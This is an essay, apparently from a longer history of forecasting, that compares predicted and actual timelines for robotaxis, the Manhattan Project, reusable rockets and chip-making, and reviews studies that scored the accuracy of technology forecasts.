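By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. They drove nearly two-thirds of those miles in the preceding 12 months, when the service was already open to the public in several cities. RAND was right that proof of safety could not come before release, but Waymo could put thousands of cars into service, so it needed far less time to cover the distance than RAND's test fleets would have.

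That distance would settle the question about deaths only if there had been none. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That works out to about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance could have kept such a small count low, but the underlying rate is unlikely to be above nine crashes over that distance, which would still be about 85 percent fewer.

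These are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million miles of Waymo driving between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even contacts too slight for an ordinary driver to call the police, so the researchers reviewed 736 reports about automated vehicles and kept only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

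ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives Waymo a crash rate 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. Across the four cities, its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than human drivers'.

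Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to the comparison with average human drivers. They argue that the average includes distracted people in old cars, so the gap may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This objection matters if the alternative to a robotaxi is a careful driver in a new car, but less so for a pedestrian, who shares the street with whoever is driving.

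Waymo also raises the injury figures for human drivers by 32 percent, because people don't report every minor crash. Without that correction, its claimed 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75 percent. The more serious limit is that the comparison covers mapped city streets in five metropolitan areas, mostly in warm places, so it provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

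Waymo cars are seldom clearly to blame for the serious crashes they are in. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the worst crashes from a period up to mid-2025, and the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

### What Waymo still needs people for

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by 2026, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It runs about 4,000 cars. Driverless rides are now ordinary in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, but they are still a tiny share of national driving. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

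The cars also have human helpers. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups. One answers calls from passengers. Another looks through a car's cameras when it is stuck and advises it, for example to go around a truck that isn't going to move, but the remote workers don't steer. The third group is gig workers who go out to the cars, for example to shut a door that a passenger left open. Brooks has cited reports that remote workers give advice every one to two miles, but the companies do not publish the figure.

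The staff who help driverless taxis cost money, and much of the reason for building the taxis was to avoid paying drivers. The staff can also become a bottleneck. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

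The arrangement had worked in smaller outages but failed when a larger fleet was operating during a larger outage. No single-car demonstration could have tested those conditions. Waymo said it would let the cars act more decisively when they have information that the power is out.

Other remaining obstacles involve both driving and local approval. Waymo stopped service in San Antonio for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads, and in May 2026 it cut back freeway driving after several safety incidents. It still can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles International Airport. Drivers in San Diego complain that its cars take up public charging stations, and officials there want more say over where it operates. More test-driving would help with flooded roads but not with airport access.

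### Tesla's service

Tesla has tried to run its service with cheaper cars that rely on cameras. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. Removing the monitors took longer than the January 2026 launch of rides without them suggested. That June, 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper, found only about 20 cars running without a monitor. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote that the whole Austin fleet now seemed to be running without monitors.

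Growth since then has been fast. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In September it opened public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November, Texas's register of driverless cars listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), an article on the enthusiast site Teslarati. Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers.

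In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say whether they included miles with a monitor on board. Human drivers would cover that distance without a death about nine times in ten, so even if all the miles were unsupervised, an absence of deaths would be weak evidence that the cars were safer. Tesla's fleet had 17 known crashes in Austin between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a monitor in the car. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't have to, so IIHS could not calculate comparable crash rates for them.

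### Brooks's predictions

Brooks thought the industry was far too optimistic. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score it every year until 2050. In most of the predictions about cars, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

If Brooks says something will happen "no earlier than 2028", he is wrong only if it happens before then. He is right even if it happens in 2060 or never. He sometimes admits that an event has taken much longer than he thought, but he still counts the prediction as accurate. His long run of correct calls therefore shows that he was seldom too pessimistic, but not that he knew when things would happen.

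His scores also depend on what "driverless" means. He says that he meant a car with no human help at all, and the companies were promising that too. In a comment from January 2019, he ruled out a person operating the car remotely. Waymo's helpers advise the car without operating it, so it is not obvious that even this wording excludes them. The definition makes a large difference to one of his predictions:

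| Predicted service | No earlier than | Strict definition | Allowing remote helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxis in a major city, with restrictions | 2021 | Correct | Nearly wrong: Chandler opened in October 2020 |
| Ten major cities | 2025 | Correct | Correct |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Probably correct | Probably correct |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Open | Too pessimistic by about eight years |

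In 2018 Brooks explained the last of these as "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today", which describes what a passenger gets. He conceded in his 2025 scorecard that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like that, eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but still need people behind the scenes, rather than mark the prediction as wrong.

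In his mid-2026 update he relaxed the definition to allow remote helpers, but only for the prediction about 50 cities, where it didn't change the result. He left the 2032 prediction under "hemming and hawing". If he had applied the relaxed definition there too, that prediction would have been a clear miss. He has a good reason to care about the helpers, since they affect whether the business can make money, but the prediction was about what the service could do.

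Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to offering a real service. He also wrote that its car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment and that he would not be surprised if it never arrived, but members of the public were riding in it eight months later.

Brooks has been more accurate about how slowly the services would spread. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and did not believe that it could then reach 50 by the end of 2027. Waymo has exceeded his 2026 forecast and is in 15 cities, or somewhat more if large suburbs are counted separately. It would still have to more than triple its count in a single year to reach 50.

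## The atomic bomb, reusable rockets and chip-making: when the remaining problems were solved and when they were not

Forecasters of fusion power and driverless cars mostly underestimated how long the work after the milestone would take. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, also had to set a date for finishing such work, and they missed it by about two weeks.

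Their milestone was the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in early December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite showed that this process could keep itself going.

A bomb also needed kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody could yet produce either in quantity. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the project would have to make it in reactors much larger than Fermi's pile.

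### The forecast given to Roosevelt

Two weeks after the Chicago experiment, a committee chaired by Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, finished its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The committee wrote that it could not predict when production would reach one bomb a month, but it gave rough odds:

| Production begins | Committee's estimate |
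|---|---|
| Before June 1944 | An extremely small chance |
| Before January 1945 | A somewhat better chance |
| By the end of June 1945 | A good chance |

The summary at the front of the same report gave a more optimistic estimate, with production starting around the end of 1944. Bush was more cautious with President Roosevelt, telling him that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but were unlikely sooner, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. Roosevelt approved the full program on December 28.

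The first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico, code-named Trinity, on July 16, 1945. The committee had allowed just under two years and seven months from the chain reaction, and the project took about two weeks longer. One explosion fell short of a bomb a month, but the United States exploded two more by August 9 and had a fourth that it did not use. The forecast was less accurate about quantity, since Bush had expected enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945.

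The December forecast was also a revision. In June 1942 Bush and his colleague James Conant had expected a bomb by early 1944, about a year and a half before one was ready. Between the two forecasts, scientists raised their estimate of the material needed for each bomb from 5–10 kilograms to as much as 25. Quoting only the December forecast would introduce a mild selection bias.

The committee's cost estimates were much too low. The actual costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

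| | Estimate, December 1942 | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (uranium) | $150 million | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant (uranium) | $10 million | $478 million |
| Plutonium plant | $100 million | $390 million |
| Heavy water plants | $20 million | $27 million |
| Whole program | $400 million | $1,890 million |

Some of these comparisons are unfair to the committee, because it had in mind only a small electromagnetic plant, which it expected to enlarge, and because the actual figures for the plants include running costs. The committee also warned that there were too many unknowns to estimate the total even approximately. Still, the project finished almost on time but cost nearly five times the estimate.

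### The obstacle found in 1944

The simplest design for a bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Each piece was too small to sustain an explosive chain reaction, but the two together were large enough. The pieces had to come together before a stray neutron started the reaction, or the bomb would go off early and fizzle. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, expected the gun to work with either material. They concentrated on the plutonium version because they could adapt it to uranium with small changes.

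Some atoms split on their own and release neutrons, a process called spontaneous fission. Plutonium-240 does this often, and it forms when ordinary plutonium left in a reactor absorbs another neutron. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), this plutonium fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator.

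If a gun had a chance p of bringing the pieces together in time at the old rate, its chance at five times the old rate would be p⁵. A 90 percent chance would fall to 59 percent, and a 50 percent chance to about 3 percent. The laboratory dropped the plutonium gun on July 17.

People on the project had foreseen the danger. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium-240 would form in reactors. A letter in Physics Today, *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*, points out that physicists had also expected high rates of spontaneous fission. They were surprised by how much plutonium-240 the reactor-made plutonium contained. Nobody could have measured that until a reactor had produced some, and by then the government was already building the plutonium factory at Hanford, Washington.

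Uranium could not easily replace plutonium. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), the uranium separation plants were behind schedule, and by the summer of 1945 the project would probably have enough uranium for only one bomb but enough plutonium for several.

The solution was implosion. This design surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeezes it until it is dense enough to explode, instead of firing two pieces together. The squeeze is so fast that a stray neutron is much less likely to arrive too soon. But it has to be almost perfectly even on all sides, which nobody had ever achieved.

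Implosion had been a low priority. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had worked on it since 1943 and had trouble making the explosions even. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even and need less plutonium. The laboratory's leaders then took more interest, but the Department of Energy says implosion still seemed unlikely to work in the summer of 1944.

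J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it around implosion within weeks. The scientists ran hundreds of experiments over the following months. They had to develop detonators so that dozens would fire at the same time, and to cast thousands of pounds of explosive in blocks that fitted together around the core. They probably settled on a final design only at the end of February 1945.

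Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, describes how uncertain the bomb's builders remained. The laboratory ordered a 214-ton steel vessel that could hold the plutonium if the test bomb failed. In the last week before the test there were too few good blocks of explosive, so the head of the explosives division spent most of a night drilling into faulty ones with a dental drill and filling the air pockets with molten explosive. Two days before the test, a full-scale implosion without plutonium gave discouraging first results. The test bomb then exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

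General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had issued a new timetable in August 1944. He promised implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well, and the test came 16 days after that deadline. He was more confident of having a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, with one or two more by the end of the year. The United States dropped the first one, called Little Boy, on Hiroshima on August 6.

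If implosion had failed, the first bomb would have come about three weeks later. The date in Bush's forecast would still have looked accurate, because it did not depend on solving implosion, the hardest problem. But production would have fallen far short of a bomb a month.

### What parallel designs, money and the customer contributed

The project's leaders tried several solutions at once because they did not know which would work. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb. They said within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

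If n approaches each have an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approach independently has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 percent with one approach, 75 percent with two, 88 percent with three and 94 percent with four. Lenfle reports that RAND economists who studied military research in the 1950s likewise concluded that there was little to gain beyond three or four parallel attempts.

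But the formula leaves out how the project recovered. By the spring of 1944 neither of its two main methods of enriching uranium was working well enough. The project had earlier rejected a third method, thermal diffusion, because it could not do the whole job. In June Oppenheimer suggested using it just to enrich the uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. Engineers eventually ran the three processes in sequence. The thermal diffusion plant cost $15.7 million, less than one percent of the program's total.

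The project also had more ways to succeed than its two bomb designs suggest, because each design could use either of two materials. Spontaneous fission ruled out only one of the four combinations, the plutonium gun. The small implosion group had used few resources while it was a backup, and its results meant Oppenheimer could move people to implosion when the plutonium gun failed. Lenfle concludes that managers should be ready to combine approaches and add new ones during a project, instead of only choosing one.

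Money helped mainly by letting the Manhattan Project build factories before anyone knew whether they would work. Groves thought in 1942 that time mattered more than money, so if one method was good and another promising, he would build both. The uranium and plutonium plants received 84 percent of the money and Los Alamos only 4 percent. Los Alamos solved implosion with a relatively small budget and a remarkable staff, but without the factories it would have had no uranium or plutonium for a bomb.

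Having the army as the customer removed several other obstacles. The army needed a few bombs and had no cheaper product to compare them with. Brookings puts the average cost at about $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. No outside regulator had to license the bomb. Bush's committee asked the president to make the government pay for any injury or damage the contractors caused, so that liability would not hold them back.

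The bomb project also accepted risks to reliability and safety that a company selling to the public could not have. The laboratory ran only one full test of the implosion bomb before it was used in the war. It never ran a full test of Little Boy, although it had tested the parts thoroughly. Two of the scientists who had helped assemble the test bomb died in radiation accidents within a year of the test.

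The same chain reaction was the first step toward nuclear electricity, which the committee discussed in 1942. It thought nuclear power could certainly be useful but might not be very cheap, because the cost of the plants would offset the saving on fuel. Reactors began supplying public grids only in the mid-1950s, more than a decade after the Chicago experiment. Electricity took longer than the bomb partly because governments had worked much harder on bombs. But a power plant also had to run safely for years near people and compete on price with other sources of electricity.

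### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle also had a large government budget, but its flights had to become cheap and routine. NASA declared it operational in 1982, after four test flights. By then its engineers had shown that a crewed spacecraft could return from orbit, land on a runway and fly again, but they still had to make such flights frequent.

One early plan for the Space Shuttle called for a flight every week, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the explosion that killed seven astronauts in January 1986. NASA lowered the goal several times, but in 1985 it still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985 and never flew more often in a year.

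The commission found that NASA had not provided the resources its schedule needed and that even nine flights had strained the system. According to an appendix to the commission's report, 1985 was a very successful year, but the 1986 schedule would be difficult to meet. The program was therefore already falling behind when the accident interrupted it.

A simple calculation shows how far behind it was:

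flights per year = number of vehicles × 365 / days between flights of the same vehicle

Experts convened by the National Academies estimated after the accident that NASA could sustain 8 to 10 flights a year with three orbiters, or 11 to 13 with four. Either way, each orbiter would fly about once every four months. With four orbiters, 24 flights a year would have required each one to fly every two months, and weekly flights would have required each one to fly every four weeks.

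Preparing an orbiter to fly again took so long because it had come back at orbital speed, protected by more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles that workers then had to inspect and repair. They also removed the main engines for inspection. NASA could see from one successful landing that the tiles had survived, but could learn little from it about how many hours of work the next flight would need.

A low flight rate also made each flight more expensive. If a program has fixed costs of F a year, such as salaries and buildings, and each of its n flights adds a cost of v, then

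cost per flight = F/n + v

Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed costs are $2.4 billion a year and each flight adds $50 million. Each flight would then cost $150 million at 24 flights a year, but about $317 million at nine. If NASA predicted the flight rate wrongly, its estimate of the cost per flight would also be wrong, even if it predicted the fixed costs and the added cost of each flight correctly. The actual cost per flight rose sharply after NASA cut back its schedule.

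The forecast of frequent flights also affected decisions about safety. NASA and the government had made the Shuttle the country's main way of reaching space. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* repeats the commission's finding that this reliance created "a relentless pressure" to fly more. Congress and the White House had added to the pressure by expecting a reliable schedule and competitive prices in the near term. After the accident, NASA planned for at most 16 flights a year, and outside experts doubted it could safely fly even that many. The government moved many satellites back to ordinary rockets.

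In 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back from orbit, after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Pieces of foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, which made the danger look smaller than it was. NASA had concluded from four test flights that the Shuttle was operational. The board that investigated the accident listed this among the organizational causes, because the Shuttle was still a developmental vehicle.

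### Falcon 9

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took a less ambitious approach to reuse. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first flew a used one in March 2017. By 2020 most of its launches used boosters that had flown before. In 2024 Falcon 9 flew more than 100 times, over ten times as often as the Shuttle in its best year.

The two programs solved different problems. SpaceX reuses the Falcon 9 booster but throws away the upper stage, which reaches orbit. The booster lifts the rest of the rocket through the thickest part of the atmosphere and turns back at roughly a quarter of orbital speed. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, each kilogram of booster has only about a sixteenth as much energy to lose as a kilogram of orbiter, so the boosters need much less heat protection and less inspection between flights.

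SpaceX could also risk failed landings. It tried its early landings after the booster had finished its work for a paying customer, so a crash destroyed only a used booster that other companies would have thrown away anyway. Engineers could change the design and try again within months. The Shuttle, by contrast, carried a crew on every flight, including the first.

In May 2018 Musk said SpaceX would fly the same booster twice within 24 hours by the end of 2019. But by the spring of 2025, the company's shortest gap between flights of the same booster was about nine days.

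This miss did little harm because SpaceX could build more boosters. Twenty boosters that each fly every two months make about 120 flights a year. NASA could not make up for slow inspections this way because it had only three or four orbiters, and each new one took years to build.

SpaceX also created much of the demand, since most of its recent launches have carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink. NASA, by contrast, had expected enough customers to fill a weekly schedule. Costs are harder to compare because SpaceX does not publish what it spends to prepare a used booster. Its advertised launch price has risen since the first reflight, so the company seems to have kept much of the saving.

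| | Space Shuttle | Falcon 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Main part reused | Crewed orbiter, back from orbit | First-stage booster, back from well below orbital speed |
| Promise | 24 flights a year by 1990 | Same booster twice in 24 hours by the end of 2019 |
| Result | Nine at most | About nine days by spring 2025 |
| Flights in a busy year | 9 (1985) | More than 100 (2024) |

The comparison supports the idea that frequent, cheap attempts help engineers remove the remaining obstacles. But it cannot separate the effect of those attempts from that of the easier physics, three decades of improvements in computers and materials, the different management, or the chance SpaceX's engineers had to study what had gone wrong with the Shuttle.

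### The chip industry's red boxes

The semiconductor industry published a list of its obstacles in advance, with a date for each, whereas rocket builders usually announce a goal and discover the obstacles later.

From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers wrote a shared plan that looked 15 years ahead. For the 2001 edition, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States worked out what chip-making would require each year if chips were to keep improving at their historical pace. They put the requirements in tables and colored each box:

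- **White:** manufacturers know a solution and are refining it.
- **Yellow:** manufacturers know a solution.
- **Red:** nobody knows a solution that could work in a factory.

The definitions were slightly different two years earlier. According to Semiconductor Digest, yellow in the 1999 edition meant that people were still pursuing a solution. A change from red to yellow could therefore mean different amounts of progress in different editions.

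The ITRS called the point where the red boxes began the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition warned that it might block further progress by 2005. The 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003, because companies were shrinking their chips faster than expected and would reach the unsolved problems sooner. Most of the red areas were now within five years.

They also warned readers not to treat every number as a certainty. They expected the industry to solve some of the red problems, perhaps late, and never to solve others, either because another technique would make them irrelevant or because progress would stop. This is much more informative than an ordinary milestone forecast, which gives a date for the goal without identifying the obstacles.

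The roadmap is also harder to score as a forecast because it was meant partly as a challenge, and some targets were set from the top down to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. A missed target may therefore be poor evidence of what the experts believed. But when hundreds of suppliers plan for the same date, the forecast can help bring about the result it predicts.

These are some of the 2001 forecasts and their outcomes:

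| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips with a half pitch of 22 nanometers | 2016 | Met, slightly early |
| A better insulator for transistor gates | About 2005 | 2007 |
| Transistors with a new shape, such as a raised fin | About 2007 | About 2012 |
| Silicon wafers 450 millimeters across | 2013 | Never adopted |
| Clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz | 2016 | About 4 gigahertz |

The half pitch, which is half the distance between neighboring lines on a chip, measures how finely a manufacturer can print. The roadmap's forecast of it, made 15 years ahead, is one of the best in this record. The forecast for the new insulator was off by only about two years, but it was wrong that low-power chips would need the insulator first. Intel introduced it in fast processors.

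A missed date is sometimes hard to interpret, as with the 450-millimeter wafer. It has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one, so a factory can make more chips at once. The larger wafers were meant to keep costs falling, and according to the forecast, the industry might need them sooner if other improvements fell behind. Manufacturers found other ways to cut costs and never thought the new equipment worth buying.

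### Late, bypassed and unsolved

Chip makers print patterns onto silicon with light. The smallest half pitch they can print in one exposure is

half pitch = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. Smaller features need a shorter wavelength or a larger NA.

In 2001 the most advanced machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. The industry expected to move to 157 nanometers and then to extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, at about 13.5 nanometers, which it planned for the mid-2000s. The theoretical limits for typical lenses are:

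| Technique | Wavelength | NA | Smallest half pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193-nanometer light in air | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| 157-nanometer light | 157 nm | 0.93 | 42 nm |
| 193-nanometer light through water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |

The industry bypassed the second technique, which used 157-nanometer light and needed lenses made from a crystal that was hard to make well enough. Engineers realized they could get finer patterns from the light they already used by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. By the middle of the decade they had largely given up on 157 nanometers, so the lens problem no longer mattered.

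Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography reached volume production in about 2019, well over a decade late. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a powerful laser. Researchers had printed test patterns with EUV long before, but for years their light sources were far too dim to expose enough wafers per hour to pay for the machine.

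Chips kept shrinking while EUV was late. Manufacturers used water-immersion lithography and then printed a single layer in several interleaved passes, which was expensive but worked. The roadmap could therefore be right about the half pitch in 2016 even though many people had wrongly expected EUV machines to be ready to produce it.

Clock speed had no such alternative. The clock sets how many steps a processor takes each second, and the 2001 roadmap had it rising from 1.7 gigahertz that year to 28.8 in 2016, about 17 times as fast. The same tables contain the assumption that later failed. A processor's power use is roughly

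power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance depends on how much wiring and how many transistors switch at each step. The roadmap had the voltage falling from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. If the capacitance stays the same, power rises by a factor of (0.4/1.1)² × 17, or about 2.3. That nearly matches the increase the roadmap allowed for a fast processor, from 130 to 288 watts.

But the voltage could not fall nearly that far, because transistors at very low voltages either switch slowly or leak current even when they are off. If the voltage had stayed at 1.1 volts, the power limit would have allowed the clock speed to rise by a factor of only about 2.2, to 3.7 gigahertz. Ordinary desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz. The calculation is crude, since it ignores leakage and changes in design, but it shows that the wrong assumption about voltage accounts for most of the error.

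The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors listed current leakage among its most important near-term challenges. Its clock-speed forecast nevertheless gave a single number for each year, with no allowance for the possibility that the problem would not be solved. When clock speeds stopped rising rapidly, manufacturers put several processors on one chip. This sped up work that could be divided among the processors, but it did not bring back the rapid increase in clock speed.

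### Comparing the conditions

When one route failed, the engineers building the bomb and shrinking chips had another that led to the same goal. Los Alamos had implosion, and chip makers could print through water and print a single layer in several passes. The Shuttle, by contrast, was supposed to replace other rockets, so its delays left the country with fewer alternatives. Every way of raising clock speed ran into the same limit on heat.

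The outcome also depended on how demanding the goal was. A few very expensive bombs were enough for the army. NASA needed dozens of cheap flights a year, so even a spacecraft that worked could fall short. SpaceX showed that such a goal can be reached, at least for part of a rocket, when failures cost little and the company can build more vehicles.

Money and a determined government do not explain the difference, since the Shuttle had both, and so did Livermore's laser, which reached ignition ten years late. Money saved time in the Manhattan Project because there were several promising approaches to spend it on. The same money might have achieved much less if physicists had found no alternative to the plutonium gun and no way to speed up uranium separation.

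Three cases cannot establish a rule. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a project had a fallback, a patient buyer, cheap failures and a modest end point, can combine in 16 ways, and a few famous projects cover only some of them. Fallbacks are also easy to find in the histories of successful projects, because people write about the one that worked. Many failed projects must have had fallbacks too. To find out how much fallbacks help, a researcher would have to choose the projects before knowing how they ended.

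## Large samples: forecasts scored and projects followed forward

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Some, such as the widespread use of computers in business, came true, but others, such as human hibernation for months or years, did not. Checking the whole list means counting both successes and failures, whereas the fusion, driving and bomb projects are well known partly because of how they turned out.

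In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges from science and industry to rate each forecast on the list from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it had not happened yet, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

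About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright suggested that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend an obvious trend.

Averaging the judges' scores produces some odd verdicts. A forecast counted as accurate if four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, although half of them thought it hadn't happened. If seven gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3, it counted as inaccurate, although only one judge thought it hadn't happened. Some forecasts were also too vague to judge, and the judges disagreed most about ones such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

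Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which might mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they thought the hundred innovations on their first list were more likely than these, they must have given each of them more than an 83 percent chance.

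On that reading, Kahn and Wiener expected more than 83 of the hundred to come true, and about 45 did. This is much worse than the usual result in tests of general knowledge, where untrained people who claim to be 90 percent sure are right 70 to 80 percent of the time. A list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but a set of predictions, although Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. It is hard to say whether 45 percent was a poor score for 1967, because nobody asked other experts at the time to rate the same list.

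### Forecasts scored by date

Kahn and Wiener gave one deadline for everything on their list. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts that each named a year for a particular event. They counted a forecast as successful if

|actual year − forecast year| ≤ 0.3 × (forecast year − year of the forecast)

The invented company from the start of this history illustrates the rule. Its machine passed the test three years late, which is just within the limit for a forecast made ten years ahead, so that forecast succeeds. Its forecast of ordinary use, made 15 years ahead, fails because ordinary use came ten years late and the limit is four and a half.

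According to the summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), about 38 or 39 percent of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those that looked further. Of nine characteristics that Fye and colleagues examined, only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert forecasts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

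The same group then expanded its collection and checked 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-range forecasts and numerical trends again did best.

Mullins, a member of that group, later applied the 30 percent rule to long-range forecasts only in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. She could verify 435, and used 423 in her main tests after removing 12 with extreme errors. About 36 percent succeeded. The success rate was 37 percent for technology, compared with 41 percent for population and 18 percent for the economy.

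In this sample, forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts. That seems to contradict the 14 percent in the earlier study, which used the same rule, but the two studies scored different kinds of forecasts. Fye and colleagues removed the few that looked more than 20 years ahead, whereas most of Mullins's sample looked that far ahead. Open Philanthropy, which paid for her study, also picked the 16 reports partly for their rigor, so the forecasters she studied may have been more careful than most.

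The rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts, so a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. If errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, the success rate stays the same, but someone planning a factory around the thirty-year forecast has to cope with an error three times as large.

Mullins compared the methods with a guesser who picks dates at random, whom she expected to succeed 21 percent of the time:

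| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 42% |
| Computer and economic models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |

She concluded that all the methods beat guessing, but her figures don't support this for expert opinion. Her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing. The experts' 17 percent was not low enough to prove that, but this doesn't show that they did better than guessing. The other four methods in the table do appear to beat guessing.

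We also don't know that expert opinion was the problem. All 58 of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and all 36 in the second row came from a single NASA report. The experts in 1964 may have been unlucky, or may have chosen harder questions. Some of their forecasts were also strangely worded. For example, they expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

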